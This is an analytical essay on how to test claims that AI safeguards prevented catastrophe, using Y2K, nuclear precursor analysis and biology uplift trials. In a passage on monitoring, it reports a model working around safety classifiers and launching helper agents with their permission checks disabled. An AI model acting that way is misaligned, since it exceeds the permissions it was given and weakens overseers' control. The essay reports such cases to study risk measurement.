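# Verifying claims that AI safeguards averted a catastrophe

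## What a claim of averted catastrophe says

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers and block some of them), ban accounts, and restrict some models to vetted users. A claim of averted catastrophe is a claim that such a measure prevented a disaster. These claims are hard to check because the absence of a disaster could mean either that the safeguard worked or that the danger never existed.

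A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards keep people safe even if it has them. Until May 2025, the leading companies made the first argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the safety blogger Stein-Perlman (2025) described how four of them switched to the second within about three months: Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. All four now said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons, and that safeguards prevented this.

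At first the companies described their safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The companies' 2026 statements rely more heavily on the safeguards. In a February risk report, Anthropic judged that, without its classifiers, a person using a publicly known jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals) to get lasting help with a weapon would be a "very significant" threat. In June it wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help even well-resourced attackers. OpenAI has since applied the same argument to hacking. In September 2026 it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach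 the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it released the model on the ground that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

If years pass without an AI-assisted attack on that scale, some people will credit the safeguards and others will conclude that the companies imagined the danger.

### Averted harm and the missing counterfactual

Call the harm that occurs with a safeguard in place H1, and the harm that would have occurred without it, with everything else unchanged, H0. Then:

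averted harm = H0 − H1

H1 can be established from records, at least roughly. H0 can't be observed because it is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had one thing been different. For example, if a classifier blocks a user who asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, an investigator could measure the block's effect only by also watching the same user receive the answer that day and following them for months. Lifting the block a week later would not recreate that situation, because the user has now met a refusal and may have given up, grown careful or moved to another model. When no catastrophe has occurred, H1 is zero and the averted harm equals H0, so the claim depends entirely on a quantity that nobody measured. Investigators can only estimate H0, and this estimate is called a baseline.

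In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 with some of them lifted. But Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme. Good behaviour among those users is weak evidence of what the general public would have done with the same model, so comparing the two releases reveals little about what the safeguards prevented.

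H0 also depends on which safeguards one imagines removing. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk of its models, which is the risk they add to that from other developers' systems, from the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Removing one company's safeguards may change little while poorly protected rivals remain on the market, since a determined user can already turn to them, but removing every company's could change a great deal. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore reach different figures for averted harm if they imagine removing different safeguards.

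Reducing a risk also differs from averting a harm. A driver who wears a seat belt for thirty years and never crashes has lowered the chance of injury, but the belt has not averted any injury. A safeguard may be well worth having even if nobody has yet tried to get past it. Most of the company statements quoted above concern risk. They become claims about averted harm only when someone credits the safeguard for the absence of incidents.

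### From a request to a disaster

For a blocked misuse attempt to count as an averted catastrophe, six things must hold:

1. Someone intended to cause mass harm.
2. That person tried to get help from the model.
3. Without the safeguard, the model would have given real help, beyond what the person could have found elsewhere.
4. With that help, the person would have succeeded in making a weapon.
5. No other barrier would have stopped the plan.
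6. The weapon would have caused harm on a mass scale.

Each of these can fail. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, so a single blocked question is a small part of any real project, though the company has no confident view on whether a short session could be enough. Help from a model also doesn't guarantee success. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks, mostly with a version of the model trained not to refuse. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and dose figures that were guesses, and users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward. OpenAI notes that a would-be attacker still needs physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials, though these barriers are not absolute. Most crimes also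 fall far short of what OpenAI calls "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The probabilities multiply, so the result is very sensitive to guesses about the later steps. Suppose a safeguard blocked a hundred attempts by people who truly meant harm, leaving only the last four conditions uncertain. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, one attempt in sixteen would have ended in catastrophe, and the expected number averted is about six. If each has a 10% chance, one attempt in ten thousand would have ended in catastrophe, and the expected number averted is 0.01. These probabilities are invented, but a count of blocked attempts is equally consistent with both. Anthropic reasons similarly about weapons of an entirely new kind. It considers each step (a well-resourced attempt, success,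 and use) plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but still ranks the threat as a priority because the damage could be so large.

Some safeguards guard against the AI system itself, in case it acts against its operators' wishes. The conditions run parallel:

1. The system has a tendency to pursue something its operators do not want.
2. It is in a position to act on that tendency, and does.
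3. The action would have worked if a monitor or an access control had not interrupted it.
4. No person and no other control would have caught it in time.
5. The consequences would have been catastrophic.

According to Anthropic, an AI system is in a position to act only if people rely heavily on it, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals on its own and conceal that it is doing so. The final condition is looser here than for misuse because the concern is actions that greatly and irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, so there may be no particular day when the catastrophe would have happened.

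Anthropic's monitoring gives an example of a chain of events that stopped early. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitors caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. If that is right, the violations were real, but the model lacked the unwanted aim that would have led to something much worse.

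### Four claims of rising strength

People who credit a safeguard may be asserting any of four things, and each requires more than the one above it in this table.

| Claim | Sample sentence | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard triggered | "The classifier blocked a question about a virus." | The system reacted to something |
| It stopped this attempt | "The block kept a would-be attacker from getting the model's help." | The user meant harm and did not get the same help by rephrasing |
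| The attempt would otherwise have succeeded | "Without the block, this person would have built a weapon." | The help was good enough, the person capable enough, and no other barrier stood in the way |
| The result would have been a catastrophe | "Without the block, thousands would have died." | The weapon would have worked at scale |

Investigators can easily establish from logs that a safeguard triggered, but this is weak evidence of an attack. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Stein-Perlman's post, said Claude Opus cut off a chat about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. Sotala guessed that genetically engineered characters in the story had set off the bioweapons filter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, so nearly everyone who triggered them must have been a student, a scientist or merely curious. A blocked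 user may also still get an answer, because when a classifier fires on Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology and can give a malicious user less help.

Public statements tend to imply a claim further down the table than the one they state. Anthropic's threat reports use "disrupted" for every case, whatever stage the operation had reached. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports that the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and mentions the models' safeguards in the same sentence. Readers will naturally infer that the safeguards prevented such activity, although the sentence does not state this. WDBO, an American news outlet, reported that people had tried to use Claude for research that "could have led to biological weapons", without mentioning the skill, materials or other barriers between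 an attempt and a weapon.

The estimate of the danger can grow in the same way, which raises H0. OpenAI described its "High" label for ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, but Fortune (2025) then dropped the caveat about evidence and presented the label as a finding, explaining that it "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. A writer can make such a change without dishonesty, just by shortening a sentence. Companies can also state the limits of their evidence. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, in tests of the model's own conduct, an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

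### The preparedness paradox and Y2K

The preparedness paradox is that the better a precaution works, the more it looks like a waste of money, because preventing the harm also removes the evidence that the precaution was needed. The standard example is the Y2K bug. Older software stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The United States spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, and almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000.

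Official reports concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said that the bug, left alone, would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending necessary in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), subtitled "Crisis Averted".

The economist Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems, yet Italy had as little trouble as Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small businesses that had ignored the warnings reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin concluded that for most systems, fixing faults as they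 appeared would have been enough.

Defenders of the repairs have answers to this. The Senate committee suggested that laggard countries had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999 or had turned their clocks back, and that neither firms nor governments had any incentive to report failures. Slate added in 2009 that American systems were larger and more complex than most, and that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States. Quiggin replies that the less advanced countries should have been more vulnerable because they relied heavily on old mainframes and code, and that last-minute borrowing of other people's fixes does not fit a problem said to require checking vast numbers of individual devices.

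The strongest clue is in the committee's own report. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 cut the forecast to 0.001%. Testers obtained that figure before the date changed, so the success of the repairs can hardly explain it, and at least that part of the threat had been much smaller than people feared. The bank and payroll repairs may still have been worthwhile. Quiggin himself accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems, and he allows for repairing the few systems that had to run without interruption. The dispute is mostly about the question at the bottom of the table, whether a catastrophe was ever coming, which no government later investigated. Twenty-five years on, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that everyone had claimed victory and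 hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### Who gains from each reading

Quiggin attributed the Y2K spending to lopsided incentives inside organisations. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing broke and take the blame if something did. Arguing for full repairs carried almost no risk, because a New Year without failures would always look like success.

Much the same is true of AI safeguards. A developer that claims to have averted a catastrophe implies that its model is powerful and that the company is responsible, which is useful when it is courting customers, regulators or, as WDBO reported of Anthropic in September 2026, buyers for its shares. Safety teams defending a budget and officials defending a rule also have reason to make the claim. Dismissing it suits developers that skip safeguards, publishers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and strip of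 their protections), opponents of regulation, and biologists tired of blocked questions. Even the developers with the strongest safeguards have some reason to conclude that the danger was small, since classifiers use computing power and annoy paying users. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reserved the option to weaken their protections if competitors do not match them.

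People who take too much credit for a quiet year are less likely to be found out than people who call the danger imaginary. A catastrophe would show that the danger was real, but nobody can observe the same year without the safeguard to check whether it made a difference.

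## What a record without catastrophe can show

Many years without a catastrophe might be evidence that safeguards work, though a single year shows little. If the danger is real and the safeguards are useless, a catastrophe should eventually happen. The lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the longer investigators must wait, and for the rare, extreme events that AI companies worry about, they must wait centuries.

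### Counting quiet years

Statisticians weigh an observation with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. To update a belief, a person multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio.

This section uses three hypotheses about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The percentages are expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* and are only illustrative here.

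| Hypothesis | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of one quiet year | Chance of 10 quiet years in a row | Chance of 270 quiet years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real, safeguards working | 0.4% | 99.6% | 96% | 34% |
| Danger real, safeguards useless | 1.25% | 98.75% | 88% | 3% |
| No added danger | 0.3% | 99.7% | 97% | 44% |

The inputs don't fit the hypotheses perfectly. They cover any human-caused epidemic of that size, with or without AI. The 0.4% also assumes that the law requires DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders, so AI safeguards would account for only part of the drop from 1.25%.

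A quiet year has a probability of 0.996 if the safeguards work and 0.9875 if they are useless. The likelihood ratio is:

0.996 ÷ 0.9875 ≈ 1.009

Someone who began the year undecided between these two hypotheses, at 50% each, should end it 50.2% confident that the safeguards work. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor, as long as the yearly chances stay the same. The number of years needed to reach odds of 10 to 1 is:

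n = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.996 ÷ 0.9875) = 2.303 ÷ 0.00857 ≈ 270

Even if the safeguards work, the chance of going 270 years without an epidemic on this scale is only about a third, so such a record would probably never appear. A single epidemic would divide the odds that the safeguards work by 0.0125 ÷ 0.004, or about 3.1, which would offset the evidence from about 130 years without one.

It is much harder to tell working safeguards from a danger that never existed. The two yearly chances are 0.4% and 0.3%, so:

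0.997 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 1.001

n = 2.303 ÷ 0.001004 ≈ 2,300

These 2,300 years would also count against the safeguards. A year without an epidemic is slightly more likely if there was no added danger, so a long run of such years gradually adds to the evidence that the danger was imaginary, even if safeguards have been preventing epidemics.

For small yearly chances, the wait is roughly 2.3 divided by the gap between them, so a larger danger would expose useless safeguards sooner. If unprotected models created a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, 11 quiet years would give 10-to-1 odds that the safeguards were doing something, provided everyone agreed that the danger was real. But those 11 years would not help against a sceptic who denied the danger, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. A perfect safeguard would bring the yearly chance back to 0.3%, the same as if there had been no danger,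 so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations would be exactly 1 however long the record ran.

### The rule of three

Another way to read a quiet record is to ask how high the yearly chance could be without making the record surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

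p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true chance were higher than this bound, n years without an event would occur less than 5% of the time.

Thirty years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of about 10% on the yearly chance of one. Lowering that bound to 1.25% takes 240 years, and lowering it to 0.4% takes 750. The approximation breaks down for very short records, but under the exact formula, two years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above 78%. The leading AI companies began to rely on their safeguards in May 2025, so their record is still shorter than two years.

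Changes in the rate of a frequent harm are easier to detect. Suppose investigators count 100 cases a month of some AI-assisted fraud, then 50 in the month after a new safeguard. If the cases arise independently, chance typically moves the monthly count by about 10 in either direction. A count of 50 is about 4.6 million times more probable if the underlying rate has halved than if it is still 100. Investigators therefore know within weeks that the rate fell, but they still have to find out why, since the police may have arrested a gang that month. A company can learn from such results whether its fraud controls are working. It can't assume that its bioweapons controls work equally well, because the attackers, the requests and often the safeguards are different.

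### Changing models and missing witnesses

The figure of 270 years assumes that the yearly chance of catastrophe stays fixed. It will change, because developers release stronger models every few months, attackers learn, and open-weight models improve. A year without catastrophe under Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence about the risk from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers far more dangerous without its safeguards, so the count of such years has to start again with each much stronger model.

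In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against a related mistake, treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. The record for AI is nearly empty, so a person who reasons this way will conclude that almost nothing can go wrong.

In some fields, investigators can make up for a short record by observing many places at once. For example, a hundred reactors running for a year provide a hundred reactor-years of experience. Investigators can't do this for a pandemic that spreads across borders, because there is only one world to observe.

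Some catastrophes would also leave nobody to record them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a blog post, describes two hypothetical civilisations that face the same chance of an asteroid strike. Civilisation A tracks and deflects asteroids, while Civilisation B does nothing. As long as B survives, its people see a clean record and conclude that doing nothing was right. If an asteroid hits, no one is left to revise that conclusion. Everyone who checks the record therefore finds it clean, whatever the risk was, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

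The post concludes that people should distrust strategies that neglect extinction risks, because these strategies look better to survivors than they are. That conclusion follows, but the argument gives no reason to think that any particular risk is high. It also applies only to disasters that kill nearly everyone, since an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, for example, would leave many people alive to record it.

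Civilisation A has a further advantage that the post does not discuss. It has a list of the asteroids it deflected, and its astronomers can calculate from each asteroid's orbit whether it would have hit without the defence. AI companies have lists of blocked requests but no comparable way to calculate what would have happened if those requests had gone through. The closest substitute comes from nuclear engineering.

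### How nuclear regulators use near misses

A precursor, or near miss, is an event that completed some but not all of the steps to a catastrophe. Precursors are far more common than catastrophes, so analysts can learn from them much sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered this method with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up in 1979 shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

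Federal law requires nuclear plant operators to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the terms of their licence. A contractor screens the reports for warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failed emergency pump. This screening removes about 85% of reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An analyst then reviews the rest and removes more of them, for example because the faulty equipment could still have done its job.

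For the events that remain, analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with a problem, such as a leak of cooling water, and splits at each safety system that should respond. At each split the system either works or fails, and each path ends with a safe reactor or a damaged core. The NRC has a computer model of these trees for each plant. Analysts record in the model which equipment failed, leave the other systems at their usual failure rates, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

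If something happened that required safety equipment, such as a loss of power at the plant, the analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 or higher, it is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

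The best-known recent case is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002, workers there found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had probably been leaking through a crack for six to eight years and had corroded the steel. Only the stainless-steel lining still held the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. Later that year, the operator found that debris could have damaged the high-pressure pumps and blocked the sump, which collects spilled water so that pumps can return it to the core. These faults had existed together for at least a year without an accident.

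The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the chance that the core would have been damaged in the year before the discovery. The most important path through the tree had three steps:

0.026 (the lid fails and causes a large leak) × 0.2 (the sump clogs) × 0.8 (operators cannot restore cooling) ≈ 0.0042

Smaller leaks and other failures brought the total to about 6.2 in 1,000. The analysts then subtracted the plant's normal risk, about a hundredth of that total, and arrived at 6 in 1,000. When the NRC (2004) announced the preliminary result, it counted only four events since 1979 with higher estimates, including Three Mile Island.

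Even so, the discovery did not avert an otherwise certain meltdown. The NRC's own figures put the chance of core damage that year at about 6 in 1,000. Core damage would also not have meant a public disaster, because the concrete containment building was undamaged. It is fair to say that the plant had been running a serious risk for a year, that the risk was growing as the metal corroded, and that the repairs ended it.

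The figure of 6 in 1,000 is also less certain than it looks, because experts had to judge how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how likely the sump was to clog. In the preliminary analysis, changing only the assumptions about the sump moved the result from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. The NRC published these alternatives next to its best estimate, so readers could see which assumptions affected the result most.

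Analysts can detect a change in risk from precursors long before they could from accidents. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the programme's first study, which examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. Analysts found 169 precursors and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, after regulators had ordered many changes in response to Three Mile Island, the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000. The NRC would have needed about 1,075 reactor-years without an accident, more than ten years for a fleet of 100 reactors, to get 10-to-1 odds for the lower rate from the accident record alone. The two estimates are comparable because the analysts used the same selection criteria for both. Sattison warns against reading trends into the later reports, since the criteria and models kept changing.

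The programme's data also show why a simple count of near misses can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An AI company that reports how many requests it blocked or how many accounts it banned is giving a similar count. The public would learn more from knowing whether any of those cases made up a similarly large share of the risk.

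In the same report, the NRC took the lack of any rising trend as a sign that its oversight remained effective. This inference has the original problem on a smaller scale, because the trend would also be flat if the plants had become safe enough to need less oversight.

### An event tree for a blocked attempt

Suppose a classifier blocks a request from someone who clearly wants to make a biological weapon. An analyst could treat this as a precursor and ask what would have happened if the model had answered. Three guesses might go into the tree:

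- a 20% chance that the person would have persisted through months of work
- a 5% chance that a person who persisted would have produced a working weapon
- a 10% chance that a person with a working weapon would have released it

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

The result is 1 in 1,000, which would just qualify as "significant" on the NRC's scale. The analyst should then subtract the risk that exists anyway, as at Davis-Besse. Here, that is the chance that the blocked person succeeds with help from elsewhere.

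But all three numbers are guesses. If the true values are each three times higher, the result is 27 times higher, at 2.7%. If they are each three times lower, it is about 0.004%. These two results differ by a factor of 729, although no single guess was off by more than a factor of three. If the three errors were unrelated, some would cancel and the result would typically be off by a factor of about seven. They are probably related, though, since a person who thinks terrorists are capable will tend to choose higher numbers throughout the tree.

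With a thousand similar attempts in a year, the high estimate implies 27 averted releases and the low estimate one every 27 years.

### Whether AI has the failure data

Sattison writes that the nuclear industry was "uniquely positioned" to start a precursor programme. The law already required detailed reports in a standard format, inspectors worked at every plant, and the penalties for hiding an event were severe. In the early studies, analysts calculated most branch probabilities from experience, dividing the number of times a system had failed by the number of times it had been tested or needed. If a pump fails to start 3 times in 1,000 tries, the branch probability is 0.3%.

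For AI, people can collect this sort of data on some of the early branches. A company can attack its own classifier thousands of times and count the failures. But nobody can run a thousand trials of whether a terrorist gives up, makes a weapon or uses it, and there are too few real cases to estimate a rate. Unlike pumps, people also respond to defences. Once attackers find a reliable way past a classifier, last year's failure rate no longer applies.

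Monitoring inside AI companies produces candidate precursors. When Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 launching helper agents with their permission checks disabled, the incident was something like a report of a faulty valve. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from it, an analyst would need a tree showing what would have to go wrong next, with a probability at each branch. Carpenter and colleagues observe that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let doctors count the harms of drugs. Drug regulators also have an advantage over analysts of AI catastrophe, because they know what a harm such as liver damage looks like.

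AI companies' safety plans have not supplied the missing estimates. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the plans that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none included a way to put probabilities on risks. The three, who wrote for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that building superintelligence today would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest estimates to show high risk. Their main argument, which does not depend on that belief, is that even a guess is worth publishing because other people can then criticise it. NASA often publishes its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

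A number that could be wrong by a factor of 27 can give a false impression of precision, which is a good reason to publish every branch of the tree along with the final figure. A reader who thinks 5% is too high a probability of producing a weapon can then put in 1% and see how the final figure changes.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to generate the missing numbers. Carpenter and colleagues borrow it from terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and requires them to estimate their losses. The same could be done for AI in repeated rounds:

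1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, step by step.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these estimates with data on any real events.
4. It publishes the story and the revised risk estimate, then starts on another story.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and spreads it in New York subway cars. The expected yearly loss is the product of the underwriters' estimates of frequency and average damage. If they expected one such attack every 500 years, with damage of $100 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. An analyst who considers only past events would leave out most or all of this. In the paper, the shortfall is (1 − π) × frequency × average damage, where π is the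 chance that the analyst thinks of the risk without the exercise. With π at 25%, the analyst misses $150 million of the $200 million.

Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the stories and estimate their probabilities, because an author who has just imagined a disaster in detail may find it too believable. Experienced underwriters can recognize that a vivid story is still very improbable. Each story should also include a turning point, a step at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. This requirement may be the most useful part of the proposal for claims about averted harm, because it makes people specify which step toward disaster a safeguard is supposed to stop.

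Nobody can check the underwriters' answers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check", but their model treats the resulting errors in the damage estimates as random, so that they cancel out on average. If all the underwriters share the same mistaken view of terrorists, more rounds will not correct it. The formula for the shortfall compares the ordinary analyst with the underwriters, not with the truth, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues also allow that nervous underwriters could exaggerate a risk enough to make a regulator ban a technology without good reason. They offer a proposal and a mathematical model but no trial, and they say the best way to find out whether the exercise is useless is to try it. If it works, it will give AI event trees better branches and more carefully considered guesses,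 but not the counted failures that the NRC started with.

### Claims that no record can test

Some claims would remain untestable even with much better data, including some about events that happen only once. For example, a company might say that its safeguards prevented a catastrophe during a particular election or in the week after a particular launch. An investigator can't calculate a rate for a situation that will never recur, but can sometimes use other evidence. The NRC estimates the probability of an accident that has never happened from pump and valve failures that happen regularly, and Quiggin could compare countries because the Y2K date change reached all of them at once. If an event has no recurring parts and affected only one place, people can only offer opinions about what would have happened.

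Another reason claims about deterrence are hard to test is that people who are deterred may leave no record. Safeguards may do much of their good by discouraging people from trying to cause harm. Someone who hears that AI companies monitor conversations may never ask a dangerous question, and so leave no blocked request, banned account or precursor to analyse. A confession or a seized diary could show that a safeguard deterred someone, but not how many others it deterred.

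Other claims become untestable because of how people defend them. Suppose a company says that a quiet year shows its safeguards are working, that a rise in blocked requests shows the danger is growing, and that an attack shows the world needs stronger safeguards. A sceptic can do the same by saying that a quiet year proves there was no danger, that the blocked requests were false alarms, and that an attack would have happened anyway. Probability theory rules out both positions. A person's confidence today has to equal the average of their confidence after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a quiet year would raise their confidence that the safeguards work, some other outcome has to lower it. In the comparison between working and useless safeguards, a quiet year multiplies the odds that the safeguards work by 1.009, and an epidemic divides them by 3.1.

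## Experiments on AI models without their safeguards

Researchers can replace some of the guesses in an AI event tree with measurements. A safeguard can avert only the harm that the unguarded model would have added, so blocking the model averts nothing if a would-be attacker could do just as well with a search engine. To measure how much the model helps, experimenters can give people the model without its safeguards and set them a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for an attack.

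Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much access to an AI model raises a person's success at a task, compared with the same person using only other resources. Because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, most experimenters compare two groups of similar people, one with access to the model and one without.

### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from drug trials:

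1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as students with no laboratory experience.
2. They choose harmless tasks and record in advance what will count as success.
3. A lottery assigns each person to one of two groups.
4. One group can use the internet. The other can use the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.
5. Judges who don't know which group produced a piece of work decide whether it passes.
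6. The researchers divide the AI group's success rate by the internet group's. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

The lottery matters because people who choose to use AI may be more capable or determined than people who don't. Switching the classifiers off matters because the trial would otherwise measure only the help that gets past the safeguards, which is the part of the danger they failed to avert. A trial with three groups (internet only, guarded model, unguarded model) would measure both the danger and the safeguards' effect on it. None of the trials below tested the same model with and without its safeguards.

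### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind from 26 June to 22 August 2025. In it, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

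Participants had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production (with a harmless virus) and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which stands in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

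Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before a lottery assigned them to groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Neither group could get outside help by email or chat. Each participant had a secret code, and two couriers with no part in the judging collected the samples and shuffled them. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried.

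Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and also with AI multiplying them by two and a half. Active Site gives the rates for the separate tasks in its own summary:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
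|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 5% | 7% |

Only nine people finished the tasks in the bottom row, so two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. To get a steadier estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that results on the easier tasks could inform the estimate for the harder ones. This gave an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the true value was above 1. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the effect of AI on a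 task like pipetting helps predict its effect on virus production.

The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the final step of molecular cloning. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. None of this produces a virus, but a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, and someone who has reached the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually.

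Anthropic began to rely on safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which was among the models in the trial. Novices who had Opus 4 without classifiers completed the core sequence no more often than novices without AI. Anyone who claims that Opus 4's safeguards stopped a novice from building a virus in the summer of 2025 has to explain this result.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Whether these results apply to newer models depends on why the AI group did no better. Uplift should grow as models improve if novices failed because the chatbot gave them wrong answers, but a better chatbot might change little if the cause was their lack of practical skill.

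Hong and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

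In November 2026 researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a planning stage of the cloning task that needs only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several candidate materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

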